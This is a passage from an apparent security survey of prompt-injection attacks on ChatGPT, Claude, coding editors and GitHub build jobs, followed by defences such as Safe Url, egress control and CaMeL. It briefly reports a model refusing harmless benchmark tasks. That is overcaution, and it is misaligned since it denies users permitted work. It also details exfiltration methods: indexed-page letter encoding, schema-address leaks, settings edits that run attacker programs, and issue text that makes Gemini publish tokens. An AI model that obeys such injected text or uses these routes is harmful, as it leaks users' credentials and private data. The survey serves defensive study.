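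Bugcrowd reproduced the leak on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware did not describe the fix, but according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

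### Tenable's ChatGPT findings

Rehberger had already described spelling out data with fixed addresses in 2023, and Tenable used the technique in seven findings on ChatGPT that it published on 5 November 2025. Here the requests came from the user's browser.

Since December 2023, OpenAI had used a check called url_safe to decide whether ChatGPT could display an image or link. Tenable found that the check always accepted bing.com. Bing gives every site in its search results a bing.com tracking link that redirects to it, so an attacker could get an approved link by having a page indexed. Nobody can change where such a link leads or add data to it, so Tenable had one page indexed for each letter and made ChatGPT display the links as images to spell out the data.

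The injected text also had to reach a model with access to private data. ChatGPT left browsing to a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT and which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. An instruction in a blog comment could control SearchGPT but could not extract private data from it. However, SearchGPT's output went straight into ChatGPT's context, so Tenable bypassed the separation by making SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. ChatGPT read these as part of the conversation when the user sent the next message. A display bug hid them from the user.

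Tenable reported the url_safe bypass on 10 December 2024. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists contacts with OpenAI up to 4 March 2025, with the flaw still open. BeyondMachines' *Multiple vulnerabilities reported in ChatGPT that enable zero-click data theft* reports that OpenAI later improved url_safe and restricted prepared links that submit a prompt automatically, but that some of the seven issues remained in November.

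| Attack | Entry point | Outgoing channel | What the user does | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image that the browser loads through Teams | Asks Copilot a work question | Server repair, May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Request from OpenAI's servers with data in the address | Asks for research on the inbox | Early August 2025; ChatGPT stopped altering addresses |
| ZombieAgent | Email or file | Requests from OpenAI's servers to a choice of fixed addresses | Asks for help with Gmail, or shares the file | 16 December 2025; limits on links from emails |
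| Tenable's comment attack | Comment on a blog | Images that the browser loads through Bing links | Asks for a summary, then sends another message | Improved url_safe; some issues still open in November 2025 |

"Zero-click" in these reports means the victim does not have to click a malicious link. The victim still has to use the assistant, but only for its intended tasks, so advice to avoid suspicious links would not have prevented any of the email attacks.

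### OpenAI's later link protections

OpenAI described its new approach on 28 January 2026. A crawler visits public web pages, much as a search engine does, and indexes their addresses without access to any user's conversations. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that is already in the index, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT must either try a different site or show the user a warning first.

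OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

By March 2026, the protection, now called Safe Url, also covered page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI says that its models refuse most attempts to extract data and that Safe Url is meant for the rest.

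The index blocks ShadowLeak because no crawler will already have seen an address that contains one employee's details. It is weaker when the attacker encodes data in the choice of which indexed pages to request. An attacker can publish 36 pages, wait for the crawler to find them, and assign each a letter or digit, so that the order of requests spells out the data. Embrace The Red notes that many websites already have enough indexed pages for this, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the method. It adds that an attacker could use thousands of pages to send more data with each request. With 1,000 pages, each request could carry almost 10 bits.

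Rehberger suggests caching pages for a few minutes or stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either measure would interfere with the 36-page version. Babo's version, which uses a different address for each position, would avoid both, but the attacker would first have to get hundreds of pages indexed. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI products may not use the protection, since the macOS and iOS apps once lacked url_safe.

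Claude's web-fetching tool had a similar gap. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul that used links on fetched pages. Paul's site claimed that Claude had to find its user's profile one letter at a time, and each page had links for the next letter. The site generated these links as Claude moved through it, so Paul needed neither a long list nor a search index. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

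*The Framing Gap*, published in August 2026, tested whether injected text could make agents disclose a secret. When the attack presented its instructions as part of the task, it succeeded 31.9% of the time against agents told to protect the secret and 38.1% against agents not told to, a difference that could be due to chance. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model reached directly through OpenAI's API leaked up to 100% of the time. Safe Url may explain part of that gap, but the researchers could not see inside the product and do not attribute the result to any one protection. If the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 would still be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

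## Attacks on coding assistants and build pipelines

A coding assistant is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and often runs commands on their computer. Many work inside an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools for running and checking programs. Like the chat assistants in the previous section, coding assistants can leak private data through a web request. An attacker may also be able to use them to run software on the programmer's computer.

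Much of what a coding assistant reads comes from strangers. Projects include other people's code and documentation, and public repositories usually let anyone file an issue (a bug report or request) or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The Hacker News lists less obvious places for injected text, such as file names, invisible characters in pasted text, and the rule files that give an assistant standing instructions. Even an MCP server that nobody has tampered with can bring in text from a stranger's pull request.

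A programmer's machine usually holds source code and credentials for repositories and cloud accounts. An attacker who obtains these may be able to change the software the programmer publishes, and so attack its users.

Even commands that look harmless can leak data. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from AWS, could run "ping" and "dig" without asking the programmer. Both commands look up domain names, which can contain private data, and an attacker who runs a domain's name server can see the names looked up in that domain. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an update of 29 July 2025 made the assistant ask for confirmation before running these commands.

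### Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster research

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, based on six months' work on AI-powered editors and the assistants that plug into them. He reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had CVE numbers, and told The Hacker News that every product he tested was vulnerable. Marzouk works at Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot was among the affected products.

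Earlier attacks mostly misused an assistant's own tools or configuration. For example, Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how injected text could make Kiro, an AI editor from AWS, change its own settings and then run an attacker's commands. Marzouk's attacks also begin with injected text and tool calls that need no approval, but they do their damage through an ordinary feature of the editor.

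### Leaking a file through a schema request

JSON is a structured text format that many programs use for their settings. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, a document that describes which fields the file may contain. Many editors download the schema automatically so that they can suggest field names and underline mistakes. Marzouk's first path uses this download to send data out:

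1. Injected text makes the assistant read a sensitive file, such as one that contains an access key.
2. The assistant writes a JSON file with a schema address on the attacker's domain, and includes the key in that address.
3. The editor requests the schema, and the attacker's server records the key in its log.

The assistant only reads one file and writes another. The editor sends the request, so a rule that makes the assistant ask before opening a web page doesn't apply.

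Reviewing the assistant's edits may not help either. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a podcast interview with Marzouk, reports that the leak still occurred in his tests when the editor showed each proposed change and asked for approval. This is probably because the editor processes the proposed file to display it, which sends the request before the programmer decides.

### Running a program through a setting

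Editors often rely on separate programs, for instance to check PHP code or record versions of a project with Git, and a setting tells the editor where to find each one. In Marzouk's second path, the assistant places malicious code in an executable file and changes one of these settings to point to it. The editor then runs the file when it next needs the program. Because the assistant only edits files, it avoids the permission it might have needed to run a command itself.

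A variation targets the workspace file, which groups several project folders and can override their settings. Both versions work only if the assistant can write files without approval. According to The Hacker News, this was the default for files inside the project, so the attack needed no action from the programmer once the injected text was in the context.

The Hacker News groups ten of the 24 CVEs by the kind of file that the assistant writes:

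| File that the assistant writes | What the editor does | Products with a CVE | Affected products without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON file with a schema address | Sends private data in a request | Cursor (CVE-2025-49150), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53097), JetBrains Junie (CVE-2025-58335) | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| Editor settings | Runs the attacker's program | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), Cursor (CVE-2025-54130), Roo Code (CVE-2025-53536), Zed (CVE-2025-55012) | Claude Code |
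| Workspace file | Runs the attacker's program | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-64660), Cursor (CVE-2025-61590), Roo Code (CVE-2025-58372) | None listed |

Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a flaw with the same impact as CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, but AWS fixed it without issuing a CVE. A flaw without a CVE is therefore not necessarily milder, and the total of 24 partly reflects which vendors chose to publish CVEs.

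### Why long-standing editor features became unsafe

Marzouk argues that the makers of AI editors left the underlying editor out of their threat models, assuming its features were safe because they had existed for years.

That assumption was reasonable when only the programmer could change a project's settings, because the editor could treat a new setting as the programmer's decision. Now an assistant can change them too, and a sentence in someone else's documentation can influence what it writes. The assistant has permission to edit the project, and the editor has permission to run programs and send requests. Together, these permissions give whoever wrote that sentence powers that neither product's developers meant to give a stranger. The editor has become a confused deputy, though its own code need not have changed.

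Marzouk proposes a remedy he calls "Secure for AI", in which vendors reconsider existing features on the assumption that an AI component may misuse them, and also check the new AI features. He expects similar gaps in build systems, cloud environments and collaboration tools.

### What "every tested product" can show

The Hacker News names nine of the affected products and adds that there were others. It describes them as popular but does not otherwise say how Marzouk selected them. They are not a random sample, so the result does not establish what share of all coding assistants is vulnerable. Even if nine randomly selected products were all vulnerable, the true share could be as low as about 72%, at 95% confidence.

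The products are also closely related. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), while Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside it. Junie runs in JetBrains editors, Claude Code works with both families, and Zed is a separate editor. If the editor is the source of the problem, as Marzouk argues, testing these nine products is closer to running three independent tests than nine.

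This does not weaken his main finding, because millions of programmers use these editors. But the result provides little evidence about assistants that run in isolated cloud machines or editors that never download schemas. It also includes no attack success rate. Resilient Cyber reports that the schema attack needs only fairly simple prompts, but the flaws show only what an attacker can do after a model has followed the injected instructions.

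Removing one automatic request leaves the others in place. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a different leak in Kiro that Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard reported on 11 December 2025. Text injected into a directory's name could make Kiro send the contents of local files to an attacker's website through its feature for fetching add-ons.

### PromptPwnd and automated build jobs

A build pipeline is a chain of automated jobs that test, build and publish a software project's code. GitHub's service for running these jobs, GitHub Actions, can start one whenever someone opens an issue or submits a pull request. Maintainers have begun to add language models to these jobs to sort issues, label pull requests and draft replies.

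In December 2025, Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, described how a stranger's issue could turn such a model against the project. Rein Daelman works for the security company Aikido, which found the pattern in GitHub Actions and in GitLab's equivalent service. The attack requires four conditions:

- Text from an issue, pull request or commit message (a programmer's note on a change) reaches the model.
- The job holds valuable secrets, such as a cloud access key or a GitHub token that can change the repository.
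- The model has tools that can run commands, edit issues or publish text.
- The attacker can start the job, or can get their text into a job that someone else starts.

The last condition varies between projects. Some jobs start only for people who have permission to change the repository, while others start for anyone who files an issue.

### The Gemini CLI repository

Daelman names only one affected project, Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding assistant. A job in that repository gave each new issue's title and text to a Gemini model for sorting. The job held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests.

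Google's developers had guarded against ordinary command injection by storing the issue's text in environment variables, named values that the system keeps separate from the command. Punctuation in an issue therefore could not add a command. But the job then copied those values into the prompt, where the model read them along with its instructions.

They had also restricted the model to four commands, for printing text and for viewing, commenting on and editing issues. This allow-list was too permissive, because editing an issue publishes whatever text the model supplies. Daelman's test issue complained about a broken login button and added a passage that imitated the project's own instructions to Gemini. The model followed the passage and replaced the issue's text with the Gemini key and the GitHub token, which anyone could have read on a public repository.

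Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so it did not obtain Google's real secrets. The result is strong evidence that Google's configuration was exploitable, but it does not show that an attacker ever exploited it. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

The evidence for wider damage is less complete. Daelman states that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but does not name them, and he acknowledges that only some of the suspect jobs had a confirmed attack route. He describes PromptPwnd as the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind and, more cautiously, as "one of the first verified instances". CyberScoop attributes the claim that it was the first to Daelman and does not endorse it. Aikido sells a scanner for these flaws and released free detection rules alongside the report.

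### Safe defaults and remedies for build jobs

Some products blocked the simplest version of the attack by default. Claude Code's GitHub action runs only when someone with write permission starts the job, unless the project's maintainers switch off this restriction. Aikido found that with the restriction off, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This worked even when the job did not copy the issue's text into the prompt, because Claude could fetch it with its own tools.

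OpenAI's Codex action has the same restriction and also removes administrator rights by default. Daelman considers it vulnerable only if maintainers weaken both settings. GitHub's AI Inference action is a simpler tool, but it has an option that connects the model to GitHub's MCP server. With that option on, injected text could cause the model to use the server's privileged tokens.

Restricting who can start a job helps, but if a maintainer starts a job to examine a stranger's issue, the stranger's text still enters the agent's context.

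Daelman recommends that maintainers limit the model's tools, keep untrusted text out of prompts where possible, treat the model's output as untrusted code, and restrict the network addresses from which a leaked GitHub token can be used. Limiting the tools has the clearest effect, because a model that can only read an issue and suggest a label cannot publish a key, whatever the issue contains. Keeping untrusted text out is rarely possible when the job's purpose is to read issues, and restricting a token's network addresses does not stop the agent from misusing it while the job runs.

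### How the editors' vendors responded

Cursor turned off schema downloads by default, which blocked the automatic request. In the forum thread *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complains that, as a result, the editor no longer suggests or checks fields, even in the standard files that describe a project. A member of Cursor's team advises turning downloads back on only in trusted projects, but agrees that this does not limit which files the assistant can read. An injected instruction in a trusted project could therefore still leak a file from elsewhere on the machine. The user and the team member both prefer VS Code's allow-list of domains for schemas, which Cursor had not yet adopted.

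Microsoft addressed edits to settings in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September. This version made the assistant ask before editing system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", which have names that begin with a dot and often contain settings. A workspace file's name usually does not begin with a dot, so a rule for dotfiles alone would miss the variation that uses a workspace file. This may be why that variation has its own, later CVE in Copilot.

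Approval prompts protect users only if they read them. In the same release, Microsoft reported that users had been turning on automatic approval for every tool without thinking enough about the consequences. It renamed the setting, so that everyone had to choose it again, and added a prominent warning. In the Resilient Cyber interview, Marzouk similarly describes programmers who face hundreds of requests and end up approving everything. He considers isolating the assistant in a container or virtual machine the most important defence.

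Microsoft later added checks at other stages. Visual Studio Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) describes a feature that lets users review text from the web before the model receives it. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* now also describes a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses an assistant's commands can reach, even after the user approves the commands. Because the sandbox covers terminal commands, it would not by itself stop a schema request that the editor sends.

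AWS published its advisory on 7 October 2025, two months before IDEsaster became public, mainly in response to posts on Embrace The Red. It also thanked Marzouk under his online name, MaccariTA. AWS had already updated Amazon Q in July to require confirmation before running several commands, and Kiro on 1 August to require confirmation before changing its own settings. Kiro's confirmation requirement applies only in Supervised mode, not in the more independent Autopilot mode.

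AWS and Embrace The Red disagree about how an attacker could reach Kiro. AWS says the attack "requires local system access to inject instructions", which suggests the attacker must already be on the machine. Embrace The Red describes indirect prompt injection from source code, which an attacker can publish for someone else to download. Embrace The Red's account fits the mechanism better, since Kiro reads source code in normal use. The AWS advisory also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as both the affected version and the fixed version. It does not mention schema requests, although The Hacker News lists Kiro as vulnerable to them.

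Anthropic responded to IDEsaster with a warning in its documentation. On 27 August 2025, the page *Add Claude Code to your IDE* had no section on security. By 12 September, Anthropic had added a paragraph explaining that when Claude Code edits files automatically, it may change configuration files that the editor then executes, which could bypass the permission prompt for commands. The paragraph suggested using VS Code's Restricted Mode, approving edits manually, or using Claude only with "trusted prompts". The last suggestion offers little protection against indirect injection from a file in the project.

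The warning still appears in the current instructions for JetBrains editors. Anthropic now adds that Claude Code's automatic modes do not approve edits to certain "protected paths" without asking. The VS Code extension now starts by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in place of the user. It also now ignores a project's own setting for the starting mode, so a downloaded repository can no longer select a more permissive mode this way.

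### The dispute over trusted repositories

When a programmer opens a new folder, VS Code asks whether they trust its authors. Until they agree, Restricted Mode disables or limits features that could run the folder's code. Several vendors treat this decision as part of their defence. In its advisory, for example, AWS stresses that some of the Amazon Q attacks needed "intentional access to a malicious file" and reminds customers that they share responsibility for security.

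The vendors have a reasonable argument when the repository itself is malicious. Once a programmer trusts a project and builds it, its build script can run harmful code without any AI, so an assistant that runs the same code may give the attacker little new. Marzouk also advises programmers to use AI editors only with projects and files they trust.

But even when a programmer trusts a repository's authors, the assistant may later read text that isn't trustworthy. The Hacker News describes an attack on Google's Antigravity editor in which a poisoned web page made Gemini collect credentials and source code, then send them out through a browser. This attack could succeed even if the programmer had written every file in the project. Strangers can also file issues in a repository after the programmer has decided to trust it.

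The programmer's consent is also weak evidence of trust if the product requires it. Claude Code's VS Code extension does not work in Restricted Mode, so anyone who wants its help inspecting an unfamiliar project must first mark that project as trusted. GitHub (2026) announced in July that VS Code users could browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it. They can now look for suspicious files first, but they still have to decide before the assistant has read anything.

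Vendors do not always cite the trust decision to deny that a flaw exists. AWS issued no CVE for the Kiro flaw that Embrace The Red reported in July 2025. In January 2026, however, AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) covered a flaw that let crafted folder names inject commands when a user opened a project in Kiro. In March, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) described another flaw that let a project run code when opened, and advised users who could not update to avoid untrusted folders.

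The clearest case came in June, when AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reported that software behind Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. AWS gave this flaw a CVE even though the user first had to trust the project. These three descriptions show that AWS no longer regards a user's decision to trust a folder as permission to run every command inside it. None of them describes an attack that requires deceiving a model, so they do not show how AWS would classify a prompt injection in a trusted repository.

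## Controls in the application and the network

Prompt hardening, instruction-hierarchy training and injection classifiers depend on a model interpreting hostile text correctly. A firewall rule or a check in the fetching code gives the same result whatever the model has read. To identify the controls that would still work after a successful injection, developers can assume that an attacker writes every tool call and check what the application would still block. OpenAI's advice to companies on deploying agents similarly says that authorisation and policy controls must remain effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

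Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes a control that fails this test. Varda is a fictional AI travel agent whose prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. But the model looks for that record in its context, so an attacker who inserts a fake payment result satisfies the rule. Amit proposes making the booking tool look up the transaction number in the payment database. The model may still treat the forged payment as real, but the tool issues no ticket. The tool should also check that the payment matches the customer and the price, or an attacker could reuse a genuine number.

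Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rank checks in the application's own code above all others because those checks don't depend on the model complying. They also looked for ready-made checks in Guardrails AI, a library for filtering what models receive and produce, and found that most did not fit their attacks, though one for SQL did. Developers will therefore have to write many of these checks themselves.

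### A safe fetching function

Adobe's developer documentation lists measures against SSRF in order of effectiveness and puts first not accepting addresses from users at all. The shop's support chatbot rarely needs to accept one. The model can supply a tracking number, and the application can build the courier's address from it. Where a tool does need a full address, its code has to check every place the request might go. This pseudocode does both:

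```
track_parcel(number):
    require number contains only digits
    return safe_fetch("https://courier.example/track/" + number, courier_key)

safe_fetch(url, key):
    key_host = host name in url
    repeat up to 4 times:
        u = parse(url)
        require u.scheme is "https" and u.port is 443
        require u.host is on the allow-list
        ips = look up u.host in DNS
        require ips is not empty and every address in it is public
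        headers = standard headers
        if u.host is key_host: add key to headers
        reply = request u.path from ips[0], giving u.host as the host name,
                with automatic redirects off and limits on size and time
        if reply is not a redirect: return reply.body
        url = the new address in reply
    stop with an error
```

The tracking number may contain only digits because dots and slashes could change the path. The allow-list has to match the whole host name, since an attacker can register a domain that begins with "courier.example". A "public" address is outside the loopback, private, link-local and other reserved ranges. Link-local addresses, which begin with 169.254 in IPv4, work only on the local network and include the usual address of the metadata service. The code should convert an IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address back to its ordinary form before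 testing it, which LibreChat failed to do.

The function connects to the IP address it has just checked, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the DNS answer afterward. As an alternative, dipsylala's *CWE 918* suggests checking the address again at the moment of connection. UnveilScan's *SSRF defense in depth* points out that a secure connection has to match the site's certificate to a host name, so the pseudocode passes the name along with the IP address. If the server sends its traffic through a proxy, the proxy may look up the name again, in which case the check has to run on the proxy.

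Automatic redirects are off because the library would otherwise follow them without repeating the checks. LangChain left redirects on in a function that downloads a web page and splits it into sections. The function validated the first address but not the addresses it was redirected to, according to an advisory that GitHub published in April 2026 and GCVE lists.

The function sends the courier's key only to the courier's host, and neither the user nor the model can specify a header. Either restriction would have interfered with Krut's attack on ChatGPT, which required ChatGPT to follow a redirect and still send a header he had chosen.

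OWASP also advises developers not to return raw responses to the client. A tool that reads pages for a model can't follow this strictly, but it can limit how much it returns, as Copes suggests in *Control server-side requests*. It should also give the same error for every refused or failed request. OWASP's *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) warns that attackers can map an internal network's open ports from connection results and response times.

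### Egress control and authentication on internal services

A safe fetching function protects only the code that uses it. LibreChat already had protections when researchers found that the field for a model provider's address used none of them. The flaw in mcp-atlassian was in code that ran before any tool. Egress control also covers code that developers overlooked, because a firewall or proxy applies the same rules to every program on the server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing traffic by default and permitting only the destinations the application needs.

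A firewall between machines can't block requests to the loopback address, because they never leave the machine. A network firewall alone would therefore not have protected TicketOracle's administrative interface, which was on that address. The developers would have to run the firewall rule on the machine itself or move the fetching tool to another machine. MDN advises against putting services that make outside requests on the same machine as sensitive internal ones.

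Internal services can also reject forged requests by requiring authentication. OWASP (2024) notes that services on the loopback address often have no login. If TicketOracle's administrative interface had required a password or key, the forged request would have reached it and failed. This works only if the fetching tool does not hold the credentials, because a server that attaches its own credentials to every internal request would authenticate the attacker's request too.

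### Protecting cloud credentials

The metadata service needs separate treatment because software on the machine has to reach it without already holding a key. UnveilScan attributes the 2019 Capital One breach, which led to a $190 million settlement, to SSRF. Later that year, Amazon introduced IMDSv2, the version that requires a session token. Software has to request the token with PUT, a request type normally used to store data, and each token lasts at most six hours.

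A page-reading tool that sends only GET requests with fixed headers can neither obtain the token nor present it. This protection fails if the attacker can choose the request method and headers, as LibreChat's Actions allowed. It also fails while the older IMDSv1 is enabled, so administrators have to require the token.

Companies can reduce the damage further by blocking the fetching program's access to the metadata service, which prevents the theft of the machine's keys. They can also give the machine's role few permissions, which limits what an attacker can do with stolen keys if the block fails.

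### Least privilege and the lethal trifecta

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The shop's order look-up should take the customer's identity from the login session and search only that customer's orders. Then, whatever order number the model supplies, the look-up won't expose another customer's address. A chatbot that answers questions from a database should use an account that can only read the relevant tables.

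Permissions on individual tools still fail to stop some attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, that permits email. Injected text can make the assistant put private data in a plausible email, which the sandbox lets through because sending email is allowed. The harm comes from combining access to the mailbox, text from a stranger and permission to send email.

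In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He notes that a single MCP server can supply all three. GitHub's official server could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private repositories, and create pull requests that revealed what it found there. Willison argues that vendors can usually close a leak in their own product but can't protect users who connect tools from different suppliers, so those users have to avoid the combination themselves. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

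### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns the trifecta into a design rule and extends it beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
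- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

The words "changes state" matter because an agent that deletes records does harm without sending anything to the attacker. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message written to make it act against its owner. Developers can drop A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, drop B by running it in a test environment with no real mail, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. An agent may also change its configuration during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

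The rule is easy to apply, but developers can misjudge its categories. If a trusted friend forwards a stranger's email, the assistant processes untrustworthy input without appearing to. Developers may also overlook a form of external communication. In EchoLeak, Copilot only wrote a reply, and the user's browser sent the data by loading an image. Meta states that the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover some risks, including false information in an agent's answer.

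### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe ways to build an agent so that text it has read can't trigger a consequential action. They give up the aim of a secure general-purpose agent and propose six narrower designs:

- **Action-Selector:** the model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results. The shop's chatbot could offer "track my order" and "start a return" in this way.
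- **Plan-Then-Execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. The text can change what an email contains but can't add another email.
- **LLM Map-Reduce:** a separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. One poisoned résumé can then misrepresent itself but can't affect the others.
- **Dual LLM:** a privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools.
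- **Code-Then-Execute:** the model writes a program that specifies all the steps, and ordinary software runs it.
- **Context-Minimization:** the application removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. For example, it can delete the user's question after turning it into a database query, so that an instruction in the question can't affect the answer.

Each pattern protects the agent by taking away some flexibility. An Action-Selector can't respond to unexpected information in an order record, because the model never reads the record. The patterns also leave values open to manipulation. If an agent's plan is to email the address on a web page, whoever controls the page chooses the recipient.

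### How CaMeL separates control flow from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the Dual LLM and Code-Then-Execute patterns with a check on where each value came from. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of a web page:

1. A privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the page. It writes a short Python program that fetches the page, has it summarised and sends the result to Julie.
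2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the page as a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model without tools receives the page and produces the summary.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from an untrusted page. Before it sends the message, it checks whether a security policy allows text of that origin to go to that recipient.

The program fixes the control flow, which is the choice and order of tool calls. An instruction on the page can alter the summary but can't add a call that emails someone else. The policy check guards against manipulated values. If the program took Julie's address from the page, the page's author could replace it with another address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a policy would then block the message.

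Other systems enforce similar limits differently. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES attaches security labels to an agent's data, Progent lets developers program an agent's tool privileges, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. The planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time without seeing the tools' output, so FIDES does not need a complete program at the start.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

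The loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 52.6% with CaMeL, while the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 6.9% to 1.8%. With the older GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the success rate of these attacks from 58.6% to zero, but also cut completed tasks from 66.7% to 26.3%. These losses are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance".

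Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a weakness in systems where several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent obtained data about job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. Each agent treated its caller as its user, so an instruction planted in the database reached the notification agent as trusted text, and that agent emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

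Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent its instruction in a message and its data in a separate set of variables. The interpreter keeps all tool output out of the message. This resembles a parameterised query, with the variables corresponding to the surname. The table gives results from MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks and 97 ordinary ones for each model and setting.

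| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
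| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 percentage points, even though no attack in this test succeeded against it without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, which understates it. On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 points, while Fable 5 lost about 20. Fable 5's figures in the table also include many harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

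Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model must write its program before any tool has returned data, so it can't add a step when the data shows that one is necessary. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

GPT-5.5's result of zero is weak evidence of safety, because an adaptive attacker might do better than the benchmark's attacks. This objection has less force against multi-CaMeL, because its interpreter applies a rule based on where an instruction came from, which an attacker can't change by rewording the instruction. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a secret, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a bank balance is low.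 When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran their tests without any security policies, so their figures cover only control flow. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policies halves CaMeL's usefulness in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, RANDORI, always enforces its policies and completes about as many of these tasks as CaMeL does without policies. Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. RANDORI has machine-checked proofs of how its labels spread, but a developer can still write a policy that permits a harmful transfer.

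A filter that lets an assistant complete far more tasks than CaMeL may look almost as secure in a small test. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks, while one filter reduced it to 7.5% and completed 90%. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and the filter three. The filter is a reasonable choice for an assistant that can do little damage. If the assistant can move money, the developer has more reason to accept CaMeL's lower completion rate, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until the filter misses it.

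### An assistant that summarises links

Suppose an employee pastes links into an assistant that runs on the company's cloud server. The assistant opens and summarises each page, and can also search the employee's documents. The table shows how the controls apply to four attacks.

| Attack | What stops it | What lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The link's host name leads to a private address | Checking the resolved address; an egress rule | Checking only the text of the link |
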